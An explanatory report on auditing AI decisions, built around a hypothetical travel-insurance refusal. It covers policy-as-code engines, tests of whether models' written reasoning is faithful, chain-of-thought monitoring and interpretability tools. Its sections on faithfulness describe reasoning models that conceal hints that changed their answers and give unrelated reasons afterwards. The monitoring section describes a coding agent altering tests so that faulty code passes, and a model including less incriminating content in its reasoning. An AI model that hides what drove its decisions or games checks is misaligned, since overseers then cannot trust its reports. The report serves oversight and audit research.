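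The perfect score warrants some caution because the researchers refined their rules on runs from the benchmarks and scored only runs whose actions their software could follow. The inconsistency matters more for explanation. When an engine allows a forbidden connection, an auditor can find and fix the faulty rule or input. But a model can allow one even with the correct rule in its prompt, and then there may be nothing in the text to fix.

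A rule in code works only if every action passes through the engine that enforces it. AWS enforces Cedar rules on tool calls that go through its gateway, so the rules would not apply to a call made by another route.

### Turning written instructions into Cedar rules

Most organisations write their policies in prose, and translating them into code by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes software that automates the translation. The software gives a language model the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and the written policy, and the model drafts rules in the policy language Cedar. A conventional program then checks the draft for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. Another model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the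 original text. The first model revises the draft using both sets of comments.

Mondl and colleagues tested this on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Another team had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave their software the same policy, kept Cedar rules only for the parts that a program can check, and added rules based on the other team's software. They then ran recorded agent sessions through the combined rules. Among sessions where the hand-coded rules had prevented every violation they covered, the Cedar rules still blocked 55.7% of the ordinary sessions and 85.7% of those with manipulative prompts. They take this as evidence that the generated rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones.

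The Cedar rules do seem to cover more, but the test doesn't show that they are good rules. Across three versions of the agent's tools, they blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary sessions in which the agent tried to change a record. A single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all 259. The paper states that it measures coverage, not usefulness. Two of the rules that blocked most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation first. An agent in a recorded session can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, so nobody knows how many of these tasks it could have completed under the rules.

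The published rules are more useful as a model for explanations. Each rule has a tag that names its source, such as section 2.4 of the policy, so an auditor can trace a blocked action to a provision. The comments in the code also show how the policy's meaning changed when it was turned into rules. The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs, but the corresponding rule forbids requests for more than 50 records, a number Mondl and colleagues chose as a plausible boundary. Another section tells the agent to confirm that a duplicate entry is intended, but the Cedar rule forbids duplicates outright. In both cases, an auditor who followed the tag would find a real provision, but not the whole reason for the block. The record should also include who chose the number or tightened the rule, and why.

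### Missing evidence

The insurer's rule doesn't correctly handle cases where nobody knows whether a waiver exists. If the waiver database is down and the application sends no value for the waiver, the condition `not input.waiver` holds and the engine returns "refuse", even though a waiver may exist. Changing the condition to `input.waiver == false` would make the engine return "continue" instead, which is also wrong because it could lead to a payment the insurance doesn't cover.

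Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, add a third answer, "review", which passes the case to a person. Their engine decides in a fixed order:

1. It denies the action if any matching rule prohibits it.
2. Otherwise it sends the action to review if a rule demands this, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
3. Otherwise it allows the action.

The order of the rules in the file makes no difference. Evidence has to be of the required type, so ten other documents can't replace one missing approval. Each item also needs a high enough trust score, which depends on factors such as its source, age and signature. If the insurer treated "send a refusal" as the action and a completed waiver search as required evidence, a database failure would send the case to a handler for review, and the record would show the missing search as the reason.

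In 60,000 generated test cases, VeriWeave gave the expected answer 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, it wrongly allowed the action in 28.7% of cases. However, the expected answers came from the same principles as the engine, so these results mainly confirm that the software does what its designers intended. A missing document also leads to review only if a rule requires that document, so an agent could still withhold a document that no rule requires, even if it contradicts the rest.

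VeriWeave stores a fingerprint of the rules with every decision and can evaluate an old request under the old rules. This separates whether the refusal followed from the rules in force that day from whether the insurer would refuse the same claim now, which are easy to confuse in a complaint. The engine can also produce counterfactuals by changing the request and deciding again. In one example, it allows an action, but sends it to review if the supporting evidence is removed and denies it if the request would send secret data outside the organisation.

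### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't express a rule such as "after reading a medical file, the agent may not contact outside services" unless the application supplies the history. Mondl and colleagues handle this with other software that summarizes the session for Cedar. It searches the user's messages for certain words to determine, for example, whether the user has confirmed that they checked for allergies. An auditor can re-evaluate the rule from a record of the summary, but also needs the messages to check the summary itself.

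Tether keeps track of an agent's history. In its main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then tries to upload the file again. The two upload commands are identical and fall under the same rule, which allows uploads of public files only. Tether allows the first and denies the second because copying the inventory changed the file's label from "public" to "sensitive". An explanation of the denial has to include the copy, so the log must preserve earlier actions in order, or at least the label and where it came from.

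To check what a command does, Tether runs it in an isolated copy of the file system and tracks which files it reads and writes. It keeps the changes only if the rules permit them. Tether can't always trace where data goes, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, it treats information as having passed between them. This is cautious, but it can make an explanation misleading. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether stopped, 17 involved commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opened secret files whether or not the agent used their contents. In such a case, the engine would give "The agent had read secret data" as its reason, which might be true only in the sense that a command had opened the files.

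Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions about earlier tool calls, such as whether something happened within a certain period or the total of a series of payments. Suppose a Dogwood rule lets an agent transfer at most $5,000 in total, and the agent makes three requests for $2,000 at the same moment. The policy engine denies the third if the rule adds up requests, but allows all three if the rule adds up completed transfers, because none has finished when the engine checks. An auditor needs the time of each request and each completion to explain either outcome.

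As InfoQ reports, Cedar's tools for proving properties of a set of rules don't work on these conditions, and the decisions are only as reliable as the event log. Sistla and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by writing Tether's rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They proved, for instance, that under their rules no sequence of allowed actions can send secret data to an outside address. The proof assumes that Tether has correctly identified each action.

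### Leaving "reasonable" to judgement

Suppose the insurance covers "reasonable" medical costs. The insurer could replace the word with a limit of 2,000 euros, which an engine can check. But the engine would then reject a fair bill from an expensive city and accept an inflated one from a cheap clinic. A standard like "reasonable" lets the decision-maker consider circumstances nobody listed beforehand, which is often why policy writers choose the word. Mondl and colleagues left out clauses that needed this kind of judgement, such as those about summarising medical information instead of copying it.

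Some evidence supports leaving room for judgement. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law and had two people decide each one independently. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, agreed with them in 97% of cases. OPA, Cedar and VeriWeave each agreed in 80%, and every error was a case they sent to review that the two people would have allowed. None of the four systems allowed anything the people would have stopped. The errors came from rules that were more cautious than the two people. Better rules might close the gap, but the model closely matched human judgement without anyone writing a detailed rule for each situation.

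The disadvantage is that nobody can re-evaluate a judgement exactly, so the record has to contain more. For a decision about reasonable costs, the insurer would need to keep:

- the wording of the standard and any guidance on it, with their versions
- everything that the person or model saw, including the bill and any price comparisons
- the handler's identity, or the model's exact version, instructions and settings
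- the verdict, the reasons given at the time, and any later decision to overrule it

Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record for policies that a model judges. It lists the policies, the session logs that the model read, the model and its version, and the result for each policy. In their example, the result is "ALIGNED", with no reasons. That may be enough to confirm that a check took place, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to contest the verdict. Kainan and Hershman describe a design and do not report on its use.

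Another of their examples resembles the travel claim. A support agent denies a refund under a 14-day policy in 17 seconds, with no human reviewer. The signed record identifies the order, the policy and the agent, and summarises the outcome in a sentence. It doesn't list the purchase date, so an auditor would have to look for it in the session log. Checking whether 14 days had passed only requires comparing dates, so a company could leave that to a policy engine and reserve the model or a person for judging exceptions, such as whether a customer had a good reason for being late.

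An engine can also enforce the process around a judgement. The insurer could write a rule that blocks any refusal of "unreasonable" costs unless the record contains a handler's verdict and reasons. A careless verdict would satisfy the rule as well as a thoughtful one. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that if too many cases go to review, people may start approving them mechanically. The insurer should therefore also monitor how many cases each handler receives and how long they spend on them.

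## Do the model's stated reasons explain the decision?

The policy engine's record can't show why the model labelled the illness in the travel claim as pre-existing. But many models write out reasons for their outputs, so the insurer's log may contain a paragraph that seems to explain the label. Researchers often take such text at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it surveyed (38%) treated a model's written reasoning as a way to make the model interpretable.

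An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output. It can be clear, sensible and medically correct without being faithful, just as an interviewer who rejects an applicant out of instant dislike can still give sound reasons.

### Three texts that might be in the file

| Text | In the travel claim | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the label | "The letter mentions earlier episodes, so the illness began before the cover." | What the model wrote on the way to the label, which may have affected it |
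| An explanation given later | The model's answer when a complaints handler asks, weeks afterwards, why it chose the label | How the model accounts for such a label when someone asks |
| A structured record | A form that the application requires before it acts, with the conclusion, the supporting passage and anything missing | What the application had in front of it when it went ahead |

Everything a language model has already written becomes part of its input for the next token. Reasoning written before the label, often called a *chain of thought*, can therefore affect the label. An explanation requested weeks later can't affect it, and because the model has no memory of computing the label, it generates that explanation from whatever input the application now provides.

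### Planting a hint

Researchers can't simply compare a model's stated reasons with its computation, so they usually test faithfulness indirectly. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by giving worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

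Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write at length before they answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, even though its answer depended on one.

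Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

| Where the hinted answer supposedly came from | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's count | Acknowledged, by keyword search and a panel of three models |
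|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Both columns describe the same texts. The keyword search counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", while Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some of the answers might have changed even if no hint had been added.

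Suppose a call-centre employee had added the note "probably pre-existing" to the travel claim. The hints in the table most similar to this note are an expert's opinion and an earlier answer, and by Claude's count the models' reasoning acknowledged these least often. So if the reasoning didn't mention the note, an auditor couldn't conclude that the note had no influence on the decision.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short account of a large computation leaves something out, and the paper found that allowing more text raised the share of hints mentioned to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it is less helpful to a customer whose explanation omits the note that changed the decision.

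Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the information, though a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, an insurer that stores only the final answer loses most of these mentions.

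### Altering the reasoning

Researchers can also change a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included an expected item, in this case Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave Einstein out, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were mild, such as pseudoscientists' use of his name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

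The share of lists with the expected item fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason. The written reasoning clearly affected the answer in these tests.

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, got nearly the opposite result for questions of fact. The method replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue from there. It allows four changes: flipping the logic, reversing a factual claim, negating a premise, or swapping cause and effect. A second model then rates the similarity *S* of the old and new answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is

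φ = 1 − S

A score near zero means the answer hardly changed. The reported experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o and flipped the logic of the first step.

| Subject | Average similarity of answers | Average faithfulness score | Runs that counted as violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 0.329 | 20% |

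A run is a violation if the agent's answer stays nearly the same despite a change to its reasoning that was strong enough to matter. In one run, Khanzadeh made the agent accept a first step that denied human-caused climate change. The agent still reached almost the same answer, with a similarity of 0.9698. Khanzadeh concludes that the agent already had its answer and added the reasoning to justify it.

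That conclusion goes too far, because Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to the usual answer. If the agent wrote "the first step is wrong, because the evidence points to human activity", that later reasoning could have produced the answer, in which case it would accurately explain the decision. An unchanged answer shows only that the altered step didn't determine it. To test the reasoning as a whole, Khanzadeh would also have had to alter or remove the correction.

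The numbers are uncertain too. The paper mentions 500 queries in one place and 30 audited runs in another, with an overall violation rate of 77%. The rates by subject can't come from those 30 runs alone, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 runs and a rate of 92% requires at least 12, for a total of at least 35.

Still, the difference between subjects is plausible. A model that has seen thousands of texts about climate change can answer without its own first step, whereas an error early in a calculation usually carries through to the result. Hao and colleagues' lists had no single correct answer for the model to return to. Labelling an illness from a doctor's letter differs from these tasks because the model can reread the letter at any point. The insurer would have to test its own task to find out how much the written reasoning matters.

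### Asking the model afterwards

Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left out the expected item. When the reason was extreme, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 5.1% of its answers, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. When the reason was mild, the rates were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. Most of the other answers gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields.

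These rates are probably somewhat too low. The researchers counted an answer as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also say they asked the question after all 30,000 altered runs, which would include runs where Einstein was still on the list and there was nothing to disclose. Including those runs could lower the rate for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the expected item in 44% of runs with a mild reason. It makes little difference for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always followed an extreme reason and almost never disclosed it.

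Follow-up questions can still be useful. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, with the original reasoning still in view. Another model, the *monitor*, then tried to work out what had happened. The follow-up helped the monitor, but less when it saw only the answer addressed to the user and not the new reasoning behind it. A complaints handler who types "why did you label this illness pre-existing?" into a chat window will usually see only the answer.

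### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token, so on a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

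In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to decipher the clue, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. METR's standard is looser than Young's. If the clue was "7 + 8 * 2" and a model wrote that it had dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, METR would count the reasoning as faithful because it shows the steps, even though the model invented the dream. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

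METR also built a detector that was given the reasoning but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the others. Suppose an insurer used an equally accurate detector to check 10,000 labels for improper influence, and 100 of them had been improperly influenced. It would catch about 99 of those and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be correct. The insurer could use the detector to choose cases for closer review, but not to decide them.

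*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) compared simple and complex hints on 11 models. With simple hints, the models silently gave the hinted answer more often than they would have without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, the largest increase was 5 points. The test can't show whether models ignored the complex hints or failed to work them out. Dhoot and Hao also found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, which most of the other models couldn't do. As models improve, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

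*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even on tasks that require it, although the paper tested only harmless behaviour and models with at most 31 billion parameters. Deciding whether a short doctor's letter describes an old illness is probably easy for a current model, so the insurer's task is closer to the simple hints, where the written reasoning is least reliable.

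The strongest argument for keeping a model's reasoning is that it can reveal an intention that the actions don't. If a coding agent changes a test so that its faulty program passes, the change may look like ordinary maintenance, but the agent may state its aim in its reasoning. OpenAI compared the two kinds of evidence in 24 test environments, some of which involved such cheating. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. But it did very poorly on a task that involved judging whether the model was trying to please the user.

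This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that developers can train models to write more informative reasoning, but how well the improvement holds up under further training is not yet known.

An auditor should therefore give more weight to what the reasoning contains than to what it lacks. If the model had written "this customer claims often, so I will treat the illness as pre-existing", the insurer would have a serious problem to investigate. The absence of such a sentence would be only weak evidence that the customer's history played no part.

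### Summaries and missing reasoning

Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and others return none. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study because they couldn't access the reasoning. An insurer that rents its model may not be able to access it either.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes three ways that reading a model's reasoning can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the reader can't understand it, or the reader understands it but draws the wrong conclusion. A summary of the reasoning can cause the first failure even if the original was complete. Suppose the model wrote "the call-centre note says probably pre-existing, and the letter mentions earlier episodes", and the summary kept only the second half. The auditor would see a medical reason and have no sign that anything was missing.

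The insurer should at least store whatever reasoning it receives and record whether it got the full text, a summary or nothing. If it needs the full text, it has to arrange access with the supplier before the first claim or run a model whose reasoning it can store itself. Even the full text might not faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision.

### TRACE and structured records

An application can require a structured record instead of relying on free text. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for agents called "Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence", which is separate from the traces that monitoring tools collect. Each record contains the agent's conclusion, the kind of reasoning the conclusion requires, the evidence for it, what was tested, what failed, what is missing, and the verdict. The application may not make any lasting change, such as storing a memory or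 approving a plan, without a record that contains a verdict.

Chang and Chang illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. A prediction model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but its own scores show that the situation is unfamiliar. The record marks the plan as on hold and includes a request for a drone observation. The agent then adds a revised conclusion without deleting the old one, and the application approves a different route.

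For the travel claim, a simplified record might give "the illness began before the cover" as the conclusion and "earlier episodes" as the evidence. It would list the episodes' dates as missing, since they aren't in the letter. The verdict could then be "hold" until someone asked the doctor, who would presumably say there were no earlier episodes.

If a model fills in the form after choosing a label, the passage it cites may be no more faithful than any other explanation. But a program can independently check some entries, for example whether the quoted words appear in the stored letter or whether a date falls before the start of cover. And if "hold" actually stops the refusal, the record helped produce the outcome, so it can explain why the application went ahead even if it can't explain why the model chose the label.

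TRACE's scores measure only how well a record follows TRACE's own rules, and Chang and Chang don't claim that TRACE improves a model's reasoning. They describe a benchmark but leave a full test of a working system for later. Nobody yet knows whether the forms would catch real mistakes or whether models would learn to fill them in plausibly.

Some researchers use "faithful" for a different property that such a form can help to check. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a step of reasoning faithful if the evidence available at that point supports it. They score a piece of reasoning by the share of its steps that lack enough support, so one unsupported step in four gives 0.25. The step "the letter mentions earlier episodes" would pass because the scanned text contained those words, even if the call-centre note had actually led to the label.

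### What the insurer can write about the label

Suppose the insurer did store the model's full reasoning, which cites "earlier episodes" and doesn't mention the call-centre note. How much the insurer can write in the file depends on what other evidence it has.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Before giving the label, the model wrote that the letter mentions earlier episodes." | The stored reasoning and the model's version |
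| "The missing word 'no' led to the label." | Reruns with and without the word |
| "The call-centre note had little effect." | Reruns with and without the note |
| "The illness was pre-existing." | The doctor's original letter and, if necessary, the customer's medical history |

The first statement is safe because it only reports what the model wrote. The second claims more, but the auditor's reruns with the corrected text support it. The reasoning was useful here even without proof that it was faithful, because it quoted the two words that the auditor then compared with the paper letter. The third statement needs its own test, since the lack of any mention of the note in the reasoning isn't enough to support it. The fourth is about the customer's health, and in this claim the original letter contradicts it.

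The insurer may also want to cite the handler's reasons. If the handler read the letter and wrote down why they agreed with the label, the file can give this as the handler's stated reason for approving the refusal, though people also give reasons that aren't the real ones. If the handler only clicked "approve", someone at the insurer can still assess the claim and write a proper justification. The file should show the date and author of that assessment, so nobody mistakes it for the reason the insurer had in May.

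## What does looking inside the model add to an audit?

The auditor of the travel claim corrected the doctor's letter and reran the model, which showed that the missing "no" had led to the label. This did not require looking inside the model. Interpretability researchers do look inside models, but whether their methods help an auditor depends on the audit question and on how reliable the methods are.

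### Readable models and recorded applications

An insurer can have an auditable application without an interpretable model, and the other way round. Here is an example of each combination:

| | The application keeps good records | Nobody keeps records |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the model** | A scorecard adds points for a late report or a missing receipt, and the application logs each answer, the total and the approval | Staff fill in the same scorecard on paper, write "refused" in the file and throw the paper away |
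| **People can't follow the model** | The travel assistant, once the insurer has repaired its log | An employee pastes the doctor's letter into a chatbot on a private account and copies the answer into the file |

With the paper scorecard, an auditor can work out the total for any set of answers but doesn't know which answers the employee ticked or whether the employee added up the score correctly. With the travel assistant, the auditor knows the exact input and output, but not how the model got from one to the other. With the chatbot, the auditor has no information to work from, including the name of the model.

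A readable model makes good records easier to keep because it usually has fewer inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. If staff mistype 1% of inputs at random, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 2% of forms for a model with two inputs. With either model, an auditor can find the error only if somebody kept the form.

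### Four kinds of tool

A language model passes its input through a series of layers. Its *weights* are the numbers fixed by training, and its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of what these numbers do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in the 2010s inspected single neurons by hand and found some that tracked brackets, quotation marks or negation. A neuron that tracks negation would interest someone auditing a letter with a missing "no". Researchers now have more systematic tools than inspection by hand.

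*Input attribution* scores each part of the input by how much it mattered. One method changes one word at a time and reruns the model. Another uses the *gradient*, which measures how much the label's score would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. In the travel claim, "earlier episodes" might get a high score and the call-centre note a low one. But the scores don't show what the model did with those words. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the attribution maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

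A *probe* is a small, separate classifier trained to detect one piece of information in a model's activations. An insurer that forbids its model to consider nationality could train a probe on the activations produced by letters from customers whose nationality the insurer knows. If the probe works, the activations contain information about nationality, but the model may not be using it. Assuming that it does confuses correlation with cause, which *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) names as a typical pitfall of probing.

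A probe that fails may be more useful to the insurer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses a model that might flatter users' political views. If a probe can't tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics, though a better probe might succeed.

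A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to split the model's activations into *features* that ideally stand for one concept each. Software usually labels the features. An auditor might find that a feature labelled "chronic illness" was active at the words "earlier episodes". The label is only a hypothesis, and Lan and colleagues warn that a feature can stay inactive in some cases that its label covers. Researchers can test whether a feature matters by strengthening or suppressing it while the model runs, which is called *steering*. Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations in words or to answer questions about them.

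A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. One way to find circuits is *activation patching*. Suppose a researcher measures how far the model prefers "new illness" to "pre-existing", and gets +3 for the correct letter and −2 for the scanner's version. The researcher runs the scanner's version again, but replaces one component's activation with the one from the correct letter's run. If the result rises to +1, that component has restored three of the five lost points, so it seems to carry much of the information in the word "no". Repeating this for every component gives a candidate circuit. According to Lan and colleagues, the ranking of components can depend on which measure the researcher chooses.

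### The exact weights and the exact input

All these methods need access to the model's internals, except for changing words and rerunning the model. The insurer doesn't have to store the activations, because an auditor who has the exact weights and input can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. A closely related version of the model is a poor substitute. When Anthropic studied how Claude Mythos Preview changed during the later stages of training, it found that the effects of individual features often changed too. Researchers also train each probe or autoencoder for a particular model, so an insurer that relies on one should keep it with the weights.

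Users of a hosted model usually have none of this. They send text to the supplier's servers and get text back, sometimes with probabilities. Casper and colleagues use *black-box* for access to only inputs and outputs, and *grey-box* for access that includes some internal information. *White-box* access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and "outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An insurer could run the tools on a downloadable model instead, but it would learn about that model rather than the one that labelled the letter.

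Suppliers have reasons to protect their weights, since a leak could reveal trade secrets and help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors access while limiting this risk. An auditor could run analyses on the supplier's servers through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room at the supplier's offices, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, found that independent evaluators still lack routine access to weights and activations. In practice, an insurer would have to ask the supplier to do the analysis, and the supplier may have an interest in the result.

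### Does internal evidence help to predict behaviour?

Someone who understands why a model behaves as it does should be able to predict what it will do in a new case. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, used this idea to compare tools for looking inside a model with simply asking it. They trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules. Each decision came with ten facts, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third to give a confident but false explanation, and a third learned no explanation.

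GPT-5.1 then received ten decisions by one of these models, together with one kind of extra evidence, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second language model applied that guess to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Extra evidence | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
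| Input attribution (best method) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it had learned to explain itself truthfully. Input attribution was nearly as good in the first column and clearly better in the last. Features and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. An auditor rarely knows which column applies, because models' stated reasons often leave out what influenced them.

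Zhong and colleagues also looked at why. Whether the rule used a fact accounted for more than half the variation in that fact's score with the best attribution method, but at most about 2% with the feature-based methods and another common tool. With several of these, the score mostly reflected which fact was being scored. In the travel claim, such a tool might report that the letter discusses earlier illness, which anyone can see by reading it, without indicating whether this decided the label.

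These were small models with artificial rules. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that perform poorly in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in a real audit. That seems reasonable, although tools designed to find rich concepts might do better on large models, whose behaviour is richer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising answers in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts. An AI agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range for the function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original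 names had apparently misled the model.

The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change how often Gemma behaved in a particular way. A claim was true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five queries to a tool, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two kinds of tool that put activations into words.

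None of the tools significantly improved how well the estimates separated true claims from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The result was similar for a second target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but one tool that describes activations identified the detail as the cause for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

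Supporters of these tools sometimes defend them as a source of ideas that an auditor can test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour without the cause. In every case, the models named the right cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

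CHIVE did not test input attribution, which did best in *Pando*, so the two studies don't conflict. It also excluded steering and patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. Karvonen and colleagues point out that predicting such results isn't useful in itself, since anyone who can query the model can run the experiment. They chose these behaviours because the answers are known, as a stand-in for harder cases where no clean experiment is possible.

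The travel claim is one of the easy cases because putting "no" back into the letter changed the rate of "pre-existing" by 89 percentage points, which would easily count as a true claim in CHIVE. The researchers paid about $1.90 in model fees for each full investigation, so an insurer can afford to test a disputed label this way even for a small insurance claim.

### Do two analysts find the same mechanism?

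An audit finding is of little use if another competent auditor would have reached the opposite conclusion. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour of a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this kind of disagreement for circuits in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model. The model's task was simple. It had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". An analyst looking for the circuit behind this behaviour must choose, among other things, how to switch off a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of such choices, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit.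 A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, for example that the behaviour arises in the early layers and involves many components.

The main result is a *flip rate*, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If six of ten analysts say "early layers" and four say "late layers", 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 53%. Mahale's flip rate was 73%. The two most common statements were that the behaviour was in the early layers (41% of analyses) and that it was in the late layers (28%). Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections.

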